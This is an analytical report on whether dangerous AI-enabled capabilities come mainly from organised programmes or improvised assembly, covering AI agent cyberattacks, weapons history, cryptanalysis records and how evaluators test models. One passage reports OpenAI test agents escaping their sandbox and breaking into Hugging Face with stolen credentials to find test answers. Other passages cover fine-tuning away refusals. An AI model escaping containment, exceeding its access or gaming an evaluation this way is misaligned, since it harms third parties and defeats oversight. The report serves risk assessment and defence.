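Many AI-written exploits don't work. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were useless and probably AI-generated. Useless exploits slow down an agent that relies on published code, as the Zhuhai operator's agent did. But an agent can test exploits with little effort. To use invented figures, if nine in ten of 300 exploits were useless, 30 would still work.

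Attackers also mostly use weaknesses that defenders already know about. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Newsweek that they are "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at a much larger scale. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, reached a similar conclusion on 30 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026) reports that the tools have affected federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure but have not changed attackers' methods, so basic defences still help.

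Agents therefore mainly let attackers carry out more attacks. An organisation that installs updates slowly used to be safe much of the time because few attackers would get round to it. Agents make it less likely to be safe, as Brundage and colleagues predicted. This supports the claim about improvised assembly if "more often" refers to the number of incidents, but it gives much less support to the claim about the worst single harm.

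Google counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with averages of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. If the average were still 11 and the flaws were unconnected, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing at least 22 in a month. So the rise is probably real, but one group can use several flaws in a single campaign, and defenders may be noticing more.

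More importantly, most of the cases above involved weaknesses that were already public. Even exploit_agent waits for the software maker to publish a fix. The zero-day count may give some indication of how well AI models find new flaws, but it is weak evidence of what attackers achieve by assembling agents.

### Who publishes the cases

Most of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the threat and promotes the company's AI Threat Defense product as the answer. Unit 42's analysis lists Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes. Anthropic has mixed motives, since its reports advertise how capable its models are but also reveal that criminals misuse them.

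The companies disclosed the unfavourable details. Unit 42 reported that the autonomous attacks failed, and Google reported the noise and the useless exploits. The exaggeration is mostly in titles and summaries, so the logs and counts are more trustworthy. CISA, which has no product to sell, gives a calmer assessment than Google's announcement but agrees about the speed.

The record is also biased in the other direction. Researchers learned about exploit_agent and the operator in Zhuhai from exposed servers, and about the attack on Taiwan from the agents' own logs. Attackers who keep their servers private are probably missing from the record, and they may be more successful. Well-funded groups are probably underrepresented for the same reason.

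### Actors and parts

Nearly all of these attackers used public or commercial parts, so the parts reveal little about whether an attack was improvised or came from an organised programme. The attackers' identity is a better guide, but investigators have often been unable to establish it. Of the nine entries below, three involve groups with known or suspected state links, and only two look ad hoc. In the better documented of those two, the agent failed and the attacker, working manually, succeeded.

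| Case | Actor | Origin of parts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, reported November 2025 | Organised: Chinese state-sponsored group | Commercial agent and open-source tools, with the group's own scaffold | Break-ins in several countries |
| HexStrike and Strix, reported May 2026 | Probably organised: suspected China-linked | Open-source frameworks and memory system, joined by the attacker | Reconnaissance, no confirmed break-in |
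| Hermes Agent and DeepSeek, May 2026 | Ad hoc: one person | Open-source scaffold, low-cost model and published exploits, with a few additions | Agent failed; 14 successes by hand |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Unknown | Two open-source agent projects, with added decision software | 85 accounts and over 2,500 records |
| Six-hour credential theft, reported September 2026 | Probably ad hoc: a criminal | Coding chatbot and the criminal's own instructions, on hijacked computers | Mass theft of login details |
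| ARTEX in South Korea, 2026 | Criminals, organisation unknown | Ready-made framework and an outside model | Data on about 67,000 people |
| ARTEX in 14 countries, October 2026 | Organised: VAPOR PANDA, China-linked | Ready-made framework, DeepSeek and a second model | Over 200 organisations attacked |
| CAIRN and PentAGI, reported November 2026 | Unknown | Open-source frameworks, one of them modified | Aerospace intrusion; scanning in Asia |
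| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Unknown, Russian-speaking | Commercial and local models in a custom framework | Stolen data found; number of victims undisclosed |

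## Organised programmes and improvised assembly compared

Easily available parts help improvisers, so the strongest evidence against the claim comes from two fields where such parts are not enough. Chemical and biological weapons need materials and practical skill that are hard to buy, and AI companies build and test their strongest models before anyone else can use them.

### Chemical and biological weapons

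Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, put far more into such weapons than most non-state groups could. By the early 1990s it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and enough money to build a plant for making the nerve agent sarin by the tonne, though the plant never reached that scale. Members used smaller amounts to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, counting victims who died years later. Thousands more people needed treatment after the attacks.

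Aum was much less successful with biological weapons. Its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. In 1993 they released anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo, but it was a strain used in animal vaccines and practically harmless to people.

Aum had no state behind it, but it had a plant, a budget and full-time scientists, so it counts as an organised programme. Its failures don't show that a smaller group must do even worse, because some of them came from Aum's own disorder, including a leader who interfered and a habit of choosing people for loyalty. A knowledgeable adviser might also have noticed that Aum had the wrong strain. Aum's record is good evidence of how hard the work was for Aum, with the information it had in 1993.

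States have killed far more people with chemical and biological weapons than non-state groups have. In March 1988, Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people, more than 200 times as many as died in the Tokyo subway attack. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. A group planning one attack would probably need fewer people than a state building a stockpile for a world war.

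In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. They had a medical laboratory but nothing like Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme, yet they harmed more people with biology than Aum did. Improvisers can therefore make many people ill with a common germ, though that is still far from causing mass deaths.

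In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI is right, one person succeeded where Aum had failed because he had decades of practice in a state programme and access to its material.

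### A trial of novices in a laboratory

AI systems can now give much better advice than Aum had, but advice is only part of the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI advice helps. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless one.

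The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They got safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instructions for the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

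The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to more than double that share, as had a panel of experts and experienced forecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

With so few successes, one more in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that AI doesn't help at all. It is much stronger evidence that most novices could not do the work within eight weeks, with or without AI.

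The other results were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

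Gains on single tasks can multiply. If a project needed three independent tasks and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed (1.4³). The trial's results for the three central tasks together almost rule out a gain that large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The models' lack of knowledge explains only part of the disappointing result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also tried. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice could hardly recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to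 learn by watching.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in one important respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so they weren't typical beginners. But the models are now more than a year old, and the participants had no specialised scaffolds or automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The trial supports giving hands-on skill a lot of weight in 2025, but it can't show how much it should get at the end of 2026.

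### Capabilities that AI companies had first

AI companies are organised programmes with thousands of staff and very large computing budgets, so they usually have a new capability before anyone outside can assemble it. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, it showed that the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, the company's researchers had used Mythos to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data.

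Neither attack affected systems in use, but the one on HAWK was serious for a candidate standard, because HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as before. Anthropic found that attack using a scaffold much like Claude Code. An outsider could have built a similar scaffold, but not the model it used.

The companies also decide who gets access. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that OpenAI would at first reserve the strongest of those abilities for trusted testers. An ad hoc group that buys the ordinary version of a model therefore may not get all the capabilities available to its developer.

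In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported more serious findings (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

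Both companies found such weaknesses on their own, so neither seems to have needed rare luck. Other developers will probably find them too once they have models of similar strength. American, British and Australian agencies responded by calling, along with eight large technology companies, for a faster move to the new standards (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

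So far these companies have used their discoveries to warn defenders. The clearest case of harm is the break-in at Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The Record reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting a flaw in the software that supplied its program packages. They then identified Hugging Face as a likely source of the test answers and broke in using stolen login details and a zero-day flaw.

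The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) adds that an internal research model OpenAI never meant to publish did most of the work. The attack log in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains more than 17,000 events.

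This is strong evidence that a programme can have a dangerous capability before improvisers do. The Zhuhai operator's agent failed, while OpenAI's agents got through two organisations' defences. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and its chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. The capability came from the programme, but the harm was accidental. A threat model that lists only people who want to do harm would miss such cases.

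### The factoring records

Two records from September 2026 are harder to classify. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers whose product is part of a public key. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers and challenged people to factor them. Longer numbers are much harder to factor, and the largest publicly factored by 2020 had 829 bits.

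On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu used a known algorithm and an existing open-source program, CADO-NFS. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped adapt the program to graphics processors (GPUs), tune it and organise the work. The main calculation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at $414,000.

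Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude adapted the same open-source program and ran it on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Running all 2,048 GPUs the whole time would have supplied 56 GPU-years, so the calculation used a little over half of that capacity.

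The earlier record took much more coordination. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) describes a calculation that ran for a few months on tens of thousands of machines worldwide. GPUs account for part of the difference, but one employee with an agent apparently did much of the programming and coordination that would once have needed a specialist team.

The method looks like improvised assembly. Lu and Weis joined a commercial agent to open-source software and used machines meant for other purposes. Neither record seems to have come from a funded, staffed and sustained programme to break RSA. The purpose was harmless because the numbers protect nothing, but someone with worse intentions could use the same method on a real key.

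The difficulty is getting enough computing power. Lu's estimate works out at about $31,000 per GPU-year, so an outsider would have had to pay around $930,000 to rent the GPU time Weis used. Real keys are also longer. A 1,024-bit key, a length found in some old systems, would take about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit number, according to the standard formula for this algorithm's running time. That would be 900 GPU-years, or roughly $28 million at Lu's rate. A company with 2,048 GPUs could do it in a little over five months if it used them for nothing else.

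This rough estimate is consistent with Weis's conclusion that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs could break 1,024-bit keys. It also shows why a few people with an agent and a credit card could not. By the same formula, breaking the 2,048-bit keys in general use would take about 35 billion times the work of the September record, which is far more than anyone can do.

The records therefore count as ad hoc by organisation, but they relied on a company's hardware. They are good evidence that agents can replace specialist staff, but they provide no evidence that agents can replace computing power. Google DeepMind combined AI agents with cryptographers to reduce the computing needed to attack 1024-bit RSA keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they found a way to forge signatures with these keys using less computing,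 and a way to factor the keys using less computing.

### Incidents, total harm and worst harm

Whether organised programmes or ad hoc groups account for more incidents depends on the field. Programmes probably account for more in drone warfare, because about four in five recorded strikes come from one war between states. Ad hoc groups may account for more cyberattacks, since small operations have become cheap, but investigators often can't identify the attackers. There have been too few chemical and biological attacks for a useful comparison.

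Programmes probably also do more total harm in most of these fields. Roadside bombs are the most likely exception, but many of the groups that planted them were well organised.

The worst harms have more clearly come from organised programmes. States carried out the deadliest chemical attacks and both nuclear attacks, and the pattern seems to hold for software too. The American and British governments attribute NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, to Russian military intelligence, and a White House estimate put its damage at about $10 billion. No known attack with assembled AI agents has done nearly as much damage.

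An invented example shows how the three measures fit together. Suppose there are 1,000 ad hoc groups, and each has a 1 per cent chance this year of carrying out an attack that kills 10 people. There are also five programmes, each with a 2 per cent chance of an attack that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is the number of actors, times the chance of an attack, times the deaths per attack:

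Ad hoc groups: 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 100 deaths

Programmes: 5 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 1,000 deaths

The ad hoc groups are expected to carry out 100 times as many attacks as the programmes. However, the programmes are expected to cause 10 times as many deaths in total, and their worst attack would kill 1,000 times as many people as the ad hoc groups' worst attack.

Changing one number can reverse the order on total deaths:

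| Change | Ad hoc groups | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Each ad hoc group has a 12% chance of an attack | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| There are 12,000 ad hoc groups | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Each programme has a 0.1% chance of an attack | 100 | 50 |

If AI changed only each ad hoc group's chance of success, it would have to raise that chance more than tenfold for these groups to cause more expected deaths than organised programmes. The laboratory trial found no effect near that size. A factor of 1.4 would raise the expected deaths from 100 to 140, and a factor of 2.62, the top of the plausible range, would raise them to 262.

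But AI could affect all three numbers for ad hoc groups at once. If it made 2.2 times as many groups willing to try, made each 2.2 times as likely to succeed, and made each attack 2.2 times as deadly, expected deaths would rise to about 1,065. Together, these three fairly modest changes would reverse the order. Someone who measured only one of them could easily conclude that AI made little difference.

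The 2 per cent figure for the programmes is the hardest number to check. Suppose five programmes had existed for 20 years. If each had a 2 per cent chance of carrying out an attack in any year, the probability of seeing no attacks would be about 13 per cent. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance, at which the two groups would cause equal expected deaths, that probability would be about 82 per cent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore favour the lower figure without ruling out the higher one.

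### What distorts the counts

Rare disasters are easy to miss in a short record. In the starting example, none of the five programmes attacks in about 90 per cent of years, and in more than a third of decades they never attack. The ad hoc groups would kill around 1,000 people over such a decade, so an analyst who relied on that record would judge them the greater threat, even though the expected harm from the programmes was ten times as high.

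Secrecy makes deaths from organised weapons programmes harder to count. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Until then, any official count of deaths from biological weapons programmes left out one of the most important cases.

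The cryptographic findings of 2026 stayed private for a shorter time. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented on claims that they had important results in code-breaking. Two days later, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to new cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The companies issued their own statement three days after that, without saying when they had made the discoveries.

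Programmes that never use their weapons may stay hidden for longer, so a count of known capabilities probably includes too few of them.

Failed improvisers are missing from the record too, but they affect the comparison differently. Someone whose home-made device doesn't work rarely reports it, and the police may never find out. This leaves the number of successful attacks unchanged but makes each attempt look more dangerous than it was. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 groups succeed and only 90 of the 990 failures become known. The record shows 10 successes in 100 attempts, a success rate of 10 per cent instead of 1. An analyst who knew there were 1,000 groups and applied that rate to all of them would expect 1,000 deaths in the example, as many as from the programmes.

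(Programmes hide failures as well. Neighbours complained about the smell when Aum released anthrax in Tokyo, but the authorities didn't learn what it was until after the subway attack.)

Early reports can also lead people to miscategorise an incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI took responsibility only on 21 July. For five days the public knew about an unusually capable AI attack but not who was behind it. Someone compiling a list of incidents that week could have attributed it to an unknown criminal, and that entry might still be there if OpenAI had said nothing.

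Even with complete information, the result depends on what counts as one incident. The table of cyber cases lists three by known or suspected organised programmes and two by ad hoc attackers. Counting targets reverses the order, because the operator in Zhuhai went after more than 460, while the Claude campaign and VAPOR PANDA's attacks together involved about 230 organisations. But most of the 460 attempts failed, and one organisation can contain many systems, so counting targets is hardly better than counting cases.

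The definition of an organised programme matters as much. This report counts the Islamic State's drone unit as one, but a dataset that divides attackers into states and non-state groups would class it as a non-state group, along with Aum, the Mexican cartels and Myanmar's ethnic armies. That classification would make the claim look much stronger, even though the facts would be the same.

### Who paid for the parts

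Cronin's history of technology also suggests that improvisers depend on organised programmes even when they have none of their own, which is an objection to the claim. The operator in Zhuhai used a model that DeepSeek trained. Publicly funded researchers wrote much of the program used for the factoring records. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency developed and thieves then stole. Criminals with far smaller budgets also used EternalBlue.

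The objection is right that programmes paid for most of the work, but programmes also depend on other people's work. The Manhattan Project started from physics that university researchers had published openly, and AI companies train their models partly on code that volunteers have given away. If a capability belonged to whoever did the earlier work it relies on, hardly any capability would belong to the programme that built it.

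Another problem with the objection is that the claim compares improvised assembly with programmes that set out to build the dangerous capability, as the National Security Agency did with EternalBlue. Moonshot, by contrast, wanted a model that was good at programming and tried to make it worse at hacking. If an attacker uses that model, Moonshot has paid for most of the ability, but the attacker has put it to a use that Moonshot tried to prevent.

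Many firms make motors and cameras for small drones, so a Ukrainian workshop depended very little on any one of them. Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, and an attacker who lost access to all of them would lose most of the capability. The attacker, by contrast, is often replaceable, as the spread of ARTEX shows. The dependence argument is therefore much stronger for software agents than for drones, at least while so few companies can train the models.

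It also implies that programmes get a capability first and improvisers get it later. Open-weight models trail public closed models by some months in security, and probably lag further behind the models that companies keep to themselves. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks with AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they expected sophisticated capabilities to become cheaper and easier for attackers to get. Their warning depends on such capabilities spreading beyond the organisations that built them.

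The same may happen with the cryptographic weaknesses. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. The two companies had planned to replace the cryptography in their own systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They presumably expect others to know about the weaknesses by then or soon after.

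## What evaluations should test

Evaluators mostly test one model at a time, shortly before release. The evidence on improvised assembly suggests that they should also test whole systems, using the best public scaffold and as much money as a real attacker would spend. They should measure uplift separately for different kinds of actor, since advice that greatly helps a novice may be useless to a state. They should also repeat the tests when new components become available, and search reports of real incidents for untested combinations.

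### An actor's distance to harm

Evaluators can measure uplift using the CSIS picture of ladders and gates. They choose a harmful outcome (the gate) and an actor, list the rungs the actor already has, and work out which of the missing rungs the AI system supplies. The actor can't reach the gate if any rung is still missing.

CSIS wants evaluators to measure six things. The Zhuhai operator's case illustrates them. The outcome was theft from exposed servers, and the actor was one person with published exploit code. The bottleneck was the time needed to find vulnerable systems. The agent sped up that search, but the operator still had to do the successful break-ins by hand. Defenders could use a similar agent to find and fix the same weaknesses.

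A test that covers only one stage can mislead. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. As a hypothetical example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the AI group would have. But in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI did not significantly affect whether they completed the central tasks. An evaluator who had seen only the written protocols would have greatly overestimated how close novices were to being able to do the laboratory work.

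CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. This would be clearly better than giving the model a single score, but it would show only whether each kind of actor could cause a harm. Evaluators also need to estimate how many actors would try and how much damage they would do.

### A risk model for computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimate the cost of attacks by worms, malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They consider only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively in 2017, and that worse versions could have cost around $100 billion.

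They concluded that the bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit, which works without the victim doing anything, gives the attacker a high level of control, and affects software on more than 10 million systems. The best evidence is EternalBlue, the stolen American exploit, which became public in April 2017 and was used by both worms within two months. Once it was available, attackers had little trouble with the other components.

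Many people would probably use such a component if they had it. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have been responsible for the major recent attacks.

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by the largest operation they can manage. At the bottom are hobbyists with a few days and $1,000, and at the top are states that can put 1,000 experts and $1 billion into one operation. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are capable of releasing such a worm by the chance that at least one is willing. This gives *p*, the class's chance of carrying out an attack that year. The chance of an attack from any class is:

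1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

They multiply this by the damage from one attack to get the expected damage. Then they repeat the calculation, assuming that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The difference between the two results is the extra risk from AI.

In the table, the numbers of actors come from their survey, but the chances of an attack are invented.

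| Class | Number of actors | Chance of an attack without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.8% | 20% |
| Criminal groups and similar | 100 to 1,000 | 2.5% | 25% |
| States such as Iran | 10 to 50 | 2% | 4% |
| The most capable states | About 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Any class | | 6.2% | 43% |

If an attack causes $10 billion in damage, the AI raises the expected damage from about $0.6 billion a year to $4.3 billion. Nearly all of that $3.7 billion increase comes from individuals and criminal groups.

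Halstead and Righetti estimate that the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. The typical respondent thought the AI would roughly triple the chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. But only 21 people answered the first round and 17 the second, of whom just four were experts, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

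The model may also underestimate the risk from large classes of small actors, which matter most for improvised assembly. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so a 25 per cent chance of capability means a 25 per cent chance that everyone in the class is capable and a 75 per cent chance that nobody is. Suppose there are 10,000 individual professionals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to attack. At least one is almost certain to be willing, so the model gives a 25 per cent chance of an attack. But if a quarter of them are capable, the chance that at least one of those 2,500 is willing is 92 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰). Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

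*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Mavroudis, Papadatos and co-authors, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. The models use an AI system's test scores to estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

The worm model is useful to evaluators mainly because it gives them a specific test. They can give moderately skilled hackers an assembled system for three months and count how many develop an elite exploit. A high score on phishing or easy puzzles would reveal much less about this risk. The test result would still not settle how much risk is acceptable. California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. The damage from another NotPetya would fall between the two.

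A threat model this narrow also leaves out other combinations. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that change their own code after release, but Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that researchers working in an isolated environment have used a freely downloadable model to build a prototype that learns as it spreads. It is also uncertain when AI will reach the assumed level. The median expert expected 2031 and the median forecaster 2029, but both answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative.

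### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reports unusually thorough tests of what an attacker could do with the company's open-weight models. OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach a "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

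*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took the role of an attacker. They first trained the model until it almost never refused, which did not make it less capable. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles with access to a command line. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least $1 million of computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

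They compared the results with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the trained model improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests and about as well on outside tests. It was slightly ahead of the open models overall, but on most tests at least one existing open model did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release.

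The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss-120b's hacking, and o3 did better. In the simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, and released it.

The attacker in this test was strong at training but weak at assembly. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds, and they say that additions such as sub-agents, specialised security software and combinations with other models might have improved the results. In hacking, they tried a few methods that needed fewer resources, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them, which is realistic only for an attacker who can retry freely.

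Someone like the Zhuhai operator can't spend $1 million on training but can connect a model to new public tools as soon as they appear. Wei and colleagues' $36 experiment is closer to that attacker's budget, while OpenAI's study is a better guide to what a well-funded programme could do with the same weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with other open models. If ten successive releases each improve on the last by only 5 per cent, none looks like a significant advance, but the total improvement is 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰). A developer therefore has to check each model against a fixed limit as well as against other open models.

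The comparison with o3 is even more outdated. It was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. OpenAI has since judged Astra to have a critical level of hacking capability, so a new open model could be weaker than the company's best closed model and still be dangerous.

### What official bodies require and do

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, come close to requiring the tests needed for this threat model. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant attackers, and must test the model as people are expected to use it, including with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". If developers know that people are using similar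 models in some system, they must consider that system unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model. A company testing a model under these rules today would almost certainly have to consider ARTEX.

The rules apply only to model developers, so publishers of a scaffold like ARTEX have no duty to test it. The code's drafters also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules, and they urged the European Commission to limit enforcement to risks specific to the most capable models. However, the Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through scaffolding. Limiting the rules to the most capable models would leave out many of the cheap models that attackers use.

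The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand access to a model for testing and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, which would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the work.

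The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain do test open models, and both tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026.

| | EU code | CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | AISI's test of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Must match attackers' and expected users' | Standard ReAct loop | No special elicitation |
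| Budget | Must be adapted to match attackers' abilities | Up to 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or 100 million on a simulated network |
| Refusals | Evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards | No version with refusals removed | Refusals hardly affected the tests |

(CAISI's weighted tokens count repeated input at a small fraction of its length, so its budgets are larger than they look beside AISI's.)

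CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users can remove an open model's refusals, and treats its results on safeguards as a lower bound. Refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, because the model never refused to develop exploits in ten test tasks. CAISI's simple scaffold may not have mattered much either, since METR found that a simple loop often does as well as an elaborate one. But CAISI notes that its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated the open models.

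Limited token budgets are likely to be the more serious shortcoming. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. As AISI points out, a fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the most worrying. In one intrusion, VAPOR PANDA's agents used 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone, 14 times AISI's limit for a whole attack on its simulated network.

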